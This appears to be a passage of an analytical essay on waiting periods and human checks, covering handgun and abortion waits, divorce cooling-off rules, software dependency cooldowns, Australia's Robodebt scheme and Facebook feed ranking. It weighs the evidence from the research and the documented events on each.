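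They estimate that giving every examiner the hours allotted to the lowest grade would reduce the number of patents by 40,000 to 45,000 a year. With the same budget, however, the office would process fewer applications, and inventors would wait longer. They cite an estimate that an extra year of waiting costs close to $12 billion worldwide. They roughly calculate that the savings on later lawsuits would more than pay for the examiners' extra time.

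### What the time is for

An applicant may wait several years for a patent decision, but the examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on it. Most of the wait is a queue, so doubling the queue would not improve the review, though ten more hours of searching might improve it a great deal. An institution can therefore take years to decide and still rush the review, and a patent office could become both faster and more careful by hiring more examiners. Management researchers still disagree about how much careful analysis helps companies. One meta-analysis suggested that its apparent benefits came from the way researchers had measured it, but McKee disputes that reading in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*.

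Extra time is also worth more while useful information is still arriving or people still have serious arguments to consider. ExComm had both in its first few days. A manager at one of Eisenhardt's slow firms, which had spent a year deciding whether to change its strategy, described the opposite situation: "You don't know any more even though you wait."

If a decision is easy to reverse, acting may teach people more than waiting would. A company can usually drop a disappointing product, and a court can cancel a bad patent, although the lawsuit is expensive and the patent may discourage competitors in the meantime. Kennedy could not have taken back an air strike, but he could start with a blockade and still order a strike a week later. The blockade let him act while postponing the more dangerous decision, and it gave Khrushchev several days to think.

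## Handgun waiting periods and other required delays

Legislatures sometimes require people to wait before they act, whereas President Kennedy chose to take a few extra days over Cuba. For example, a buyer may have to wait a week for a handgun, or a couple may have to wait a month for a divorce. Places adopted these waiting periods at different times, so researchers can compare outcomes with and without them.

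A required wait can prevent harm in several ways. An angry or despairing person may calm down, new information such as a background check result may arrive, or a relative or doctor may have time to step in. Some people may also give up because waiting is too much trouble, whether or not they had good reasons to go ahead. This is easy to mistake for a change of mind, because either way fewer people go through with the act.

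### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose gun deaths in a state fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people after it adopts a waiting period. They might have fallen anyway, so researchers also look at a state that did not adopt one. If deaths there fell from 9 to 8 over the same years, the estimated effect of the wait is

(8 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −1 death per 100,000.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It accounts for lasting differences between the two states and removes any change that affected both equally. The estimate is wrong if the states' trends would have diverged even without the law, perhaps because one state also hired more police. Researchers can check whether the trends were similar before the law, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

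Most studies use every state and many years at once, with an equation such as

log(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × wait + other factors + error,

where "wait" is 1 in the years a state has a waiting period and 0 in other years. If β is −0.10, the wait lowers deaths by about 10 per cent.

### Gun homicides

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) applied this method to every change in state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. Most waits lasted two to seven days. The study also counted a state as having a wait if buyers needed a permit for both dealer and private sales, because getting a permit takes time.

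Gun homicides fell by about 17 per cent (β = −0.186). The 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 5 to 28 per cent. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have switched to other weapons. The fall began only when the waiting-period laws took effect. Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods were preventing about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 states that had them in 2014 (counting Washington, D.C.), and would prevent another 910 a year if the remaining states adopted them.

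A state may pass a waiting period while changing other things that affect violence, so Luca and colleagues ran a second test on the Brady Act. This federal law imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 so that police could check each buyer's background. Nineteen states had a new wait only because of this law. The wait ended in November 1998, when an instant check replaced it. The estimate for 1990 to 1998 was again 17 per cent.

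This second test is more convincing because those states did not choose the wait. But the Brady Act also introduced background checks in many of the same places, so the result depends on separating the effects of the two. In the simplest version of the test, which ignores background checks, the fall is about 10 per cent and could easily be due to chance. The 1970–2014 estimate also shrinks, to about 12 per cent, if the equation allows each state its own long-run trend and adjusts for economic and demographic changes. It is also smaller when small states count as much as large ones.

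Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found that waiting periods had no significant effect on homicide. In a conference draft using data from 1990 to 2013, they looked separately at killings by partners, where sudden anger should matter most, and found no effect there either. They also found signs that states with higher homicide rates were less likely to pass a waiting period, which makes the states that passed one harder to compare with the others.

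Another reason to doubt a fall as large as 17 per cent is that a wait at a licensed shop does not delay purchases elsewhere. Edwards and colleagues cite research in which around 80 per cent of criminal offenders reported getting their guns through secondary or illegal markets. If the same share applies to killers, waits at shops would have to stop about 85 per cent of the other gun homicides (17 ÷ 20) to reduce the total by 17 per cent. That still seems a large effect for a delay of a few days, although waits could do more than this suggests if they also reduce the number of guns that later reach the secondary market, and permit laws often cover private sales directly.

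### Gun suicides

The case that the impulse fades is much stronger for suicide. In one study that Edwards and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of people who survived a near-lethal attempt had deliberated for less than an hour. Most people who survive an attempt later die of something else. Attempts with a gun are also unusually likely to be fatal, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. A waiting period can therefore save a life by keeping a gun out of reach until the worst hours have passed, even if the person's problems remain.

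Edwards and colleagues found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 per cent, with no significant rise in suicides by other means. Luca and colleagues at first found a reduction of 7 to 11 per cent, but the reduction disappeared once they controlled for both state trends and other changes.

Among newer studies, Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a fall of about 5 per cent, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, from the fifth year after each law began. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county death records from 1959 to 2019. Psychiatric News describes a study of state suicide rates from 1981 to 2024.

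| Source | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | −17% | −7% to −11%, or none with state trends and controls |
| Edwards and colleagues | No significant effect | −2% to −5% |
| Arnold and Priestley, reported by ICPSR | | −5% |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | −1% (−13% to +14%) | −2% (−9% to +6%) |
| Hadah and colleagues | | −12% |
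| Study reported by Psychiatric News | | −13% |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals. Most of the suicide estimates are negative, but they differ by a factor of six.

One way to judge estimates of how much waiting periods reduce gun suicide is to ask what share of people who die by gun suicide bought the gun very recently, because a short wait can interrupt only those purchases. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in Tennessee and Washington State in which about 5 per cent had obtained the gun within two weeks, and a smaller one in New Hampshire in which at least 8 per cent had bought or rented it within a week. Estimated reductions of 2 to 5 per cent fit these figures well, and 12 or 13 per cent looks too high unless waits also reduce gun ownership. The 5 per cent figure may be too low for a state without a wait, however, because Tennessee already had a 15-day wait before the Brady Act.

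Hadah and colleagues use a newer form of difference-in-differences that avoids a problem with the older one. States adopted waits at different times, so the older form can compare a late adopter with an early one whose death rate is still changing because of its own law. But some of their results are hard to accept. They report a fall of 0.92 deaths per 100,000 for the whole population and 14.4 per 100,000 for white people. White people make up most of the American population, so a fall that large among them should have lowered the overall rate by at least 7 per 100,000.

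Their results for repeal are also odd. When states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6 per cent. Easier access to guns should not raise other suicides more than gun suicides, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the adoption and repeal results and suggest several explanations, including other policies that changed at the same time.

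Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. This is consistent with the delay itself mattering, since people who live near such a state can drive there and buy a gun the same day.

Comparing waits of different lengths could help show whether they work by giving an impulse time to fade or by deterring buyers with an added burden. Edwards and colleagues found that waits of a week or more did no better than shorter ones, which is consistent with impulses passing within a day or two. Hadah and colleagues found that each additional day helped. Few states changed the length of their waits, so neither result is very reliable. None of these studies measured how often a friend or doctor used the time to intervene.

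### What reviewers and courts have concluded

The research organisation RAND has reviewed this literature repeatedly. Its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. In January, RAND (2026) announced the last scheduled edition of its review, which covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. The new edition still associates waiting periods with fewer suicides and some reduction in homicides, according to a summary by the website We Are The Mighty.

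More studies do not solve the basic shortage of data. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that researchers have only about 50 states to compare and that gun homicides are statistically rare. Most of the studies in the table also draw on many of the same law changes and death records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had its own data. A small reduction in gun suicides is likely, and a reduction in gun homicides is possible but much less certain.

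American courts have been deciding whether waiting periods violate the constitutional right to bear arms. New Mexico adopted a seven-day wait in 2024. In August 2025 a federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit (2025), held that the law was probably unconstitutional. It objected that the state made people wait without any individual reason to think them dangerous, and that the law had no exemption for people who were themselves in danger. A dissenting judge estimated that the law would save about 37 lives a year. The Office of the Governor of New Mexico quoted that figure in *Gov. Lujan Grisham statement on court ruling against 7-day waiting period* (2025).

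The court was right that a waiting period can harm people in danger. Someone whose former partner is threatening to kill them may want a gun immediately. Homicide studies partly account for this harm because their totals include anyone killed for lack of a gun, but they leave out people who survived an assault or spent the wait afraid.

Maine's 72-hour wait has survived so far. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it (Andrews, 2026, *Supreme Court won’t hear challenge to Maine’s 72-hour waiting period*). A month later, a federal court halted New Mexico's waiting period, according to a gun-rights website (Edwards, 2026, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*). Florida has conceded that its wait is unconstitutional, but a federal judge blocked the repeal, according to Charles (2026, *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second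 Amendment*).

### Abortion: time to think or an extra journey

Supporters of abortion waiting periods also argue that people need time to reconsider. From 2015 Tennessee required a woman to visit a clinic for counselling and return at least 48 hours later for the abortion. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (2021), Lindo and Pineda-Torres compared Tennessee with other states before and after the change. The law raised the cost of an abortion and increased the share that took place in the second trimester, after about three months of pregnancy.

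A two-day waiting period for an abortion can turn into a much longer delay because the woman needs two appointments. She may have to travel, take time off work and arrange childcare twice. If the clinic is fully booked, the second visit may be weeks away. Later abortions also generally cost more, which adds to the expense of the extra trip.

Tennessee is only one state, and other things may have changed there at the same time. Myers, in *Cooling off or Burdened?* (2021), studied laws from many states. She separated those that require two visits from those that let a woman receive the information by telephone, post or computer and visit once. The two-visit laws delayed abortions and reduced their number, while the one-visit laws had little effect.

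Both kinds of law give a woman time to think. If many women had been deciding in haste, the one-visit laws should have reduced abortions as well. The evidence therefore supports the explanation that the burden of a second visit caused the reduction. A legislator who wants fewer abortions may still consider the two-visit laws a success, but their effect is not evidence that women changed their minds.

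A handgun buyer who has to wait usually also has to return to the shop, and the handgun studies cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the second trip as clearly as Myers's comparison does. Edwards and colleagues found that permit requirements, which can involve considerably more effort than a simple wait, added nothing to the effect on suicide. This is weak evidence that burden matters less for handguns than for abortion.

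### Divorce: waits in South Korea and China

Since 2008 South Korea has required couples who agree to divorce to wait before the divorce becomes final, generally three months if they have children and one month if they do not. Some courts had begun to require shorter waits a few years earlier. In *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (2013), Lee used this difference in timing between courts and found that the waits reduced divorces.

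Some of these couples had probably changed their minds, since a decision to divorce can follow a bad quarrel. But Korean courts also encouraged counselling, which may have persuaded some couples to stay married, and the extra trip to court may have discouraged others. The number of divorces is also a poor measure of whether people are better off. Preventing a gun suicide is plainly good, but a marriage that continues may be happy, miserable or violent.

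China introduced a 30-day wait for divorces by mutual agreement in January 2021. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time, and afterwards both must return to request the certificate, or the application lapses. The number of registered divorces fell sharply that year. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, because it began everywhere on the same day, leaving no region for comparison. Some couples had also hurried to divorce before it took effect, which raised the figure for 2020 and lowered the one for 2021. Others may have gone to court, where the 30-day rule does not apply.

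The Chinese rule lets either spouse block a divorce they had both agreed to. This gives couples who agreed in anger a useful chance to stop, but it also gives an abusive spouse another month to pressure a partner who is trying to leave.

### Door-to-door sales: a right that few people use

With a cooling-off right, unlike a waiting period, the agreement takes effect immediately and the buyer then has some time to cancel it without penalty. In the United States, a federal rule from the 1970s gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. The rule is meant to protect people who agree to buy something under pressure from a salesperson in their home.

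Sovern surveyed sellers for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) and found that buyers rarely cancel, even though sellers must tell them in writing that they can. The cooling-off rule applies nationwide, so a difference-in-differences study can't compare states with and without it. The survey also relied on sellers' accounts of their own customers, and companies with many cancellations may have been less willing to answer.

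A low cancellation rate could mean that most buyers are satisfied. It could also mean that sellers behave better because they know a customer can cancel, in which case the right helps people who never use it. Sovern's less favourable interpretation is that written notices are easy to overlook, and a buyer may not read the paperwork until the three days have passed.

A buyer who changes their mind during a handgun waiting period can simply not go back to the shop, but a buyer with a cooling-off right has to find the form, fill it in and send it before the deadline. If the buyer does nothing, the purchase stands even if the impulse to buy has faded as quickly as lawmakers hoped, much as a drug was approved before 1962 if the FDA reviewer did not act.

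### Waiting to install new software

Most software contains packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish on public registries. Automatic tools look for new versions and can add them to a project within minutes. An attacker who takes over a popular package can therefore reach thousands of projects before anyone looks at the altered code.

In September 2025, an attacker stole a maintainer's login details and published altered versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that developers download these packages more than two billion times a week in total. The altered code changed cryptocurrency addresses in users' browsers. Other developers noticed, and the registry, npm, removed the altered versions after about two hours.

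Two hours is a very short correction lag compared with those for leaded petrol or thalidomide, but it is long for a program that installs updates within minutes. That November, the software engineer William Woodruff argued that projects should wait some days before installing a new version, a practice he called a dependency cooldown (Willison, 2025). He examined ten attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026). A seven-day wait would have protected projects from those eight.

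Other attacks were detected even sooner. Datadog Security Labs reports that people discovered the altered versions of Axios, another popular package, after about three hours, and that the packages in the s1ngularity attack were available for about four. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a wait could have blocked most of the short-lived ones. But the review covers attacks that were found and publicised, so it may leave out those that stay hidden longest.

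Makers of software tools adopted the idea quickly. Two package managers, pnpm and Yarn, added a setting for a waiting period in September 2025, according to Willison (2026), and npm followed some months later. GitHub then made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Nesbitt describes a proposal to give every tool such a setting, so that defenders could bring their response to automated attacks "back into the realm of human intervention".

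These three days give other people time to examine the new version, find any tampering and get the registry to remove it. The delay does not depend on an impulse fading, and it is hardly a burden because the tool applies it automatically.

ActiveState, which sells software security products, objects that anyone who waits is relying on someone else to find the problem. If every project waits three days to install software, and people discover attacks only after installing it, no one will discover an attack until the fourth day.

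Whether waiting protects a project depends on how many others wait. Suppose somebody notices an attack once 1,000 projects have installed the altered version, which normally takes two hours. If 90 per cent of projects wait three days, the others will take about 20 hours to reach 1,000 installations. That is well within the three days, so the projects that waited are safe. If 99 per cent wait, the remaining 1 per cent will take 200 hours, or more than eight days. By then the projects that waited will have started installing the altered version too.

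The objection is weaker if specialists can find attacks without waiting for victims. GitHub expects security researchers and automatic scanners to examine new versions during the three days, and they can read the code or run it on an isolated computer. Patients in other countries took thalidomide first, but nobody has to put a new package into a working product to test it. How well this would work if almost everyone waited is still unknown, because the published detection times come from a period when many projects installed updates immediately.

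Waiting also delays good updates. Some new versions repair flaws that attackers already know how to use, and three more days without the repair can do more harm than the wait prevents. GitHub therefore exempts security updates from its default wait. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues more broadly that a wait delays a trusted developer's urgent repair as much as an attacker's altered version. Sonatype sells security products, but it accepts a short wait as a reasonable fallback.

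A wait does little against patient attackers. If they hide a flaw in a new version and leave it inactive for months, a three-day wait may end before anyone notices anything unusual. Waits may even encourage this, since an attacker who knows that most projects wait three days has a good reason to keep the code inactive until the fourth day.

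## Robodebt: what happened when a welfare agency removed a human check

A waiting period gives people time to check a decision before it takes effect. The Australian government removed such a check in the scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, claimed debts from welfare recipients without first checking what they had earned each fortnight. According to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*, the government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for at least A$1.7 billion in debts it had claimed from about 400,000 people.

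The scheme's computer applied a rule simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. Government lawyers had doubted the rule before the scheme began, and the department kept using it for almost three years after critics publicly explained its flaws.

### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, while employers reported annual pay to the tax office, and the department had compared the two since 2004. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the comparison worked before Robodebt. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government.

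The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most suspicious. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could spread a year's pay evenly over the period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual figures.

Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers about a person's pay. It wrote to the person, who had to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the person didn't answer or left gaps, the computer divided that figure equally among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

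Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and lives on benefits from January to June. This person earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight.

The person truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but the computer calculates A$1,000 of unreported income for each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rule), the supposed overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 per cent "recovery fee", which the system often added automatically, would raise the debt to A$6,435.

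Averaging did no harm to people with steady pay, and it sometimes worked in a person's favour. The computer averaged over the recorded period of employment, so it would also have given the right answer in this example if the employer had told the tax office that the job ended in December. But the recorded dates could be wrong. Glenn describes a woman who left a job in November 2010, although the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The department claimed A$5,874.53 from her and later reduced the debt to zero.

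People could easily agree to a false debt because the annual total they saw could be correct. A security guard with irregular shifts saw the right total online, accepted it and received a debt of A$3,777.43. This debt too fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment.

To disprove a debt, people needed records that were often five or six years old, and some of their former employers had closed. The tax office required people with simple finances to keep records for only two years. Some letters went to old addresses, so the recipients first heard of the debt from a collection agency. In six of Glenn's case studies, the department originally claimed a total of A$20,597, which was later reduced to A$1,717. These six people had all complained, so their debts were probably less accurate than most.

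### From 20,000 investigations a year to 20,000 letters a week

News reports often say that the department went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week, but the two figures count different things. The old annual figure counts investigations by staff, while the weekly figure counts the first letters, which asked people to explain a discrepancy. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, describes the weekly figure as automated debt notifications, and Bushell-Embling (2017), in *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system*, calls them debt collection notices. Neither description can be right, because according to Glenn, 126,571 people received debt notices under the automated system in all of 2016. At 20,000 a week, the department would have reached that number in less than seven weeks, and the full rollout had begun in September.

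Glenn's annual figures give a better comparison.

| Period | How the department handled discrepancies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Staff investigated and could get records from employers | About 20,000 a year |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | Staff applied the new approach by hand | 100,000 |
| July 2016 to June 2017 | Mostly automated | About 783,000 planned |

The planned total was 39 times the old one. It rose fivefold before automation, once staff no longer had to collect evidence from employers. Automation was meant to increase it another eightfold.

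The shortage of staff had also forced the department to choose which cases to review. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, concluded in 2023 that the 20,000 files staff reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpayments (reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The hundreds of thousands of uninvestigated discrepancies were therefore less likely to be real debts, but the government expected to save about A$1 billion by pursuing them.

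Bushell-Embling also mentions a reported error rate of 20 per cent. Glenn objected that this was only the share of people who explained the discrepancy and ended up owing nothing, which had been about the same under the old process. He was right that asking someone to explain a discrepancy is not an error. But the figure leaves out people who never replied, and their debts were especially likely to be wrong because they were calculated from only an average.

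In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter. The Royal Commission later concluded from the pilot that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The pilot report had recorded few appeals, which may have looked reassuring even though people who can't find old payslips have little evidence to support an appeal. The department told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

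### What officials knew before 2017

The Department of Social Services, a separate ministry responsible for welfare policy, obtained legal advice in 2014 that using averages to decide people's entitlements might not be consistent with the law. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, but the proposal did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official at Human Services had intentionally misled officers at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

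In November 2016 a person with a debt of A$2,495 was due to challenge it at the upper level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. A lawyer at Human Services recommended cancelling the whole debt, partly because defending it would cost more than it was worth and partly because averaging might come up at the hearing.

The tribunal's lower level ruled against averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish its rulings. Other people with the same problem had to bring their own cases, usually without knowing that anyone had won.

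By late December 2016 the scheme was a national scandal, but the people best placed to deal with it were on summer leave, including the head of Human Services, its chief lawyer and its most senior specialist in benefits law. On 4 January the acting head, whose background was in property and procurement, told a minister that the approach had been in use for about 30 years. The claim was convincing because staff had used averages for decades, though as a last resort, and officials who knew little about averaging could repeat it in good faith.

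One manager testified that at about this time she suggested declaring a major incident, so that the department could re-examine the scheme's assumptions. She said her superior angrily refused.

### Almost three more years

The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it, and the Ombudsman began an investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. It criticised the confusing letters and the unfair demand for old records, and made eight recommendations, including clearer warnings about averaging. The department accepted them all and resumed the scheme.

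Human Services could now point to an independent report that had found the scheme consistent with the law. The Ombudsman asked again in 2018 whether averaging was legal, and the department replied that it was using the best available evidence. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the investigation's recommendations, which had made the system easier to use, though it was still unlawful.

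A court case finally ended the practice. In January 2019 Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned that the government had taken her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Carney (2019), a law professor, writes that Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address and said she owed A$2,754 for student benefits from 2012. After she sued, the government reduced the debt to A$1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

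In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. On 19 November an internal email told staff to stop claiming debts on averages alone. The government conceded Amato's case the following week. The court stated in its orders that there was "no probative material" to show that she had earned her income evenly through the year, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

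The scheme lasted 52 months, from July 2015 to November 2019. For the first 18 months, most of the public did not know what was wrong with it. Social Services had the 2014 advice all along, but the Cabinet committee was not shown it. The scheme continued for the remaining 34 months mainly because of a refusal to act, although misleading answers to the Ombudsman also prolonged some of the ignorance. The Royal Commission judged that in early 2017 the scheme "should then have been abandoned or revised drastically" (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2023).

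The refusal affected many people. The first year's manual reviews and the automated debt notices of 2016 could account for at most about 227,000 of the 400,000 people with unlawful debts, even if every review and notice had led to one. At least 170,000 people therefore received their debts later.

The speed of the automated letters helped people notice the harm. The first year's 100,000 manual reviews caused no comparable outcry, but complaints reached the Ombudsman within weeks of the full rollout. The Ombudsman received only 331 complaints between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. Although the problem came to light quickly, the department did not decide any faster.

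### Refunds and two settlements

In 2020 the government began to reverse the debts. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. These two sums seem to overlap, since the unlawful debts totalled roughly A$1.7 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, a wider count.

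Victims had also brought a class action, and the government settled it in November 2020 on the day the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay A$112 million in interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that the victims' lawyers had not seen, and in 2024 they sought to reopen the settlement.

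A judge approved a new settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the settlement at A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. It also puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Under the split proposed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a company that financed the case would get A$71 million of the compensation, leaving claimants an average of about A$3,200 each. The government did not admit liability.

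People who choose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment, for example because the debt made them ill, will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. By then, some will have waited more than twelve years since receiving their debt. Some of the harm is irreversible. Several people died by suicide after receiving debts, and the Royal Commission found that these deaths did not lead either department to review the whole scheme.

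The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It did not refer the two for prosecution because a court could not have used their most important admissions.

Some of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aimed to reduce the delays described above. The commission proposed that the tribunal's replacement publish important first-level rulings, that Social Services finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it would not, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

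### How staff numbers had limited the harm

If the department had applied the same unlawful rule to only 20,000 cases a year, it would have handled about 87,000 by November 2019. Instead it claimed unlawful debts from about 400,000 people. The time before correction is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rate. The difference is much smaller than the jump from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week would suggest, because the department did not keep up the weekly pace.

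If the department had kept its old duty to find evidence, staff numbers would have limited the harm even with the new software. The computer could still have sent 20,000 letters a week, but a compliance officer would have had to contact an employer about every unanswered one. The number of debts would have depended on how many payroll records the staff could obtain. The department removed this limit when it shifted the burden of proof to recipients, and most of the resulting mistakes stood for years because appeals were slow.

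Human involvement did less to protect people in other ways. Employees warned their managers that the system would produce false debts. In January 2017, one took these concerns to a journalist and also reported that staff were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence people had already provided. The letters kept going out whether or not staff agreed with them. However, staff had applied the new approach to 100,000 cases by hand in the scheme's first year, so having people carry out a bad rule had not stopped it either.

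In October 2013, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan introduced an automated system that went further and accused people of fraud. The system sent people a questionnaire about discrepancies in their records. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty and demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that it also averaged earnings, spreading a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks.

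The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after almost two years, and finished reviewing the old ones in 2017. It found that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 decisions the computer made alone were wrong. (An often quoted figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.) Staff had some part in another 22,600 decisions, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, but a human check is a poor safeguard if almost half the accusations that pass it are false. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a lawsuit by victims.

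### Injustices that passed through many hands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved far more human judgement than Robodebt. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay a whole year's childcare support over small paperwork mistakes. Some were told to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a computer program helped choose whom to investigate, but officials handled the cases, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh reading of the law until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

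In Britain, faulty accounting software called Horizon falsely showed money missing from local post offices. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran them, mostly of theft or false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions. Investigators still questioned the accused, lawyers prepared the charges, and magistrates, judges or juries heard the cases that went to trial. In December 2019, a court established that Horizon's errors could have caused the shortfalls, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

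Those prosecutions produced about one conviction a week, while Centrelink sent 20,000 letters a week. The work each case required kept the numbers down, but it did not protect the people who were convicted, some of whom went to prison. The slow pace may also have helped hide the pattern. Many of the accused were strangers in different towns, and some later testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having problems with Horizon.

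## Facebook's feed: ranking changes in days, research in years

The people the Post Office accused could not easily find out that others were in the same position. Facebook's users have a similar difficulty because each sees a different feed, the list of posts that appears when they open the site. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can compare all these feeds, and it can change how posts are ranked within days. Outside researchers often need Meta's data to study the feeds, and by the time they publish, Meta may have replaced the feed they studied.

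Critics blame the feed for political hostility, misinformation and unhappiness among teenagers. Scientists still disagree about much of this, whereas the harms of lead and thalidomide are now well established. This case is therefore mainly about how long it takes to find out whether a fast-changing product is harmful.

### How a company ranks a feed

Early feeds simply put the newest post first. Most large platforms now start with the posts that a user is most likely to respond to, as testimony published by MIT (2021) explains. In a simple version, software estimates the chance that the user will take each possible action, multiplies it by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

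score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 3. A cousin's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.23. A post attacking a politician has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.17 and appears lower. If the company raises the weight of a comment to 15, the photo scores 0.35 and the attack scores 0.65, so the attack appears first, although neither the posts nor the user has changed.

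Before a company changes its ranking for everyone, it usually runs an A/B test. It gives the new ranking to a small random group of users, compares them with users who still have the old one, and extends the change if the results look good. The test can be quick because it uses data the company already records, such as clicks and viewing time. It is much less likely to show that people have come to dislike their political opponents, unless someone surveys them.

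### The 2018 change and the documents that explained it

Facebook's early ranking system aimed to increase clicks, likes, comments and the time people spent on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would instead favour "meaningful social interactions". He wanted people to talk more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. He said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, since users had been commenting and posting less.

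Under the new scoring system, a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30, but people also write long comments when they are furious. By 2019 Facebook's researchers were warning that publishers and political parties had begun to post angrier material because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative. In 2020 Facebook weakened one of the ranking signals for posts about politics and health, but did not make the same change everywhere.

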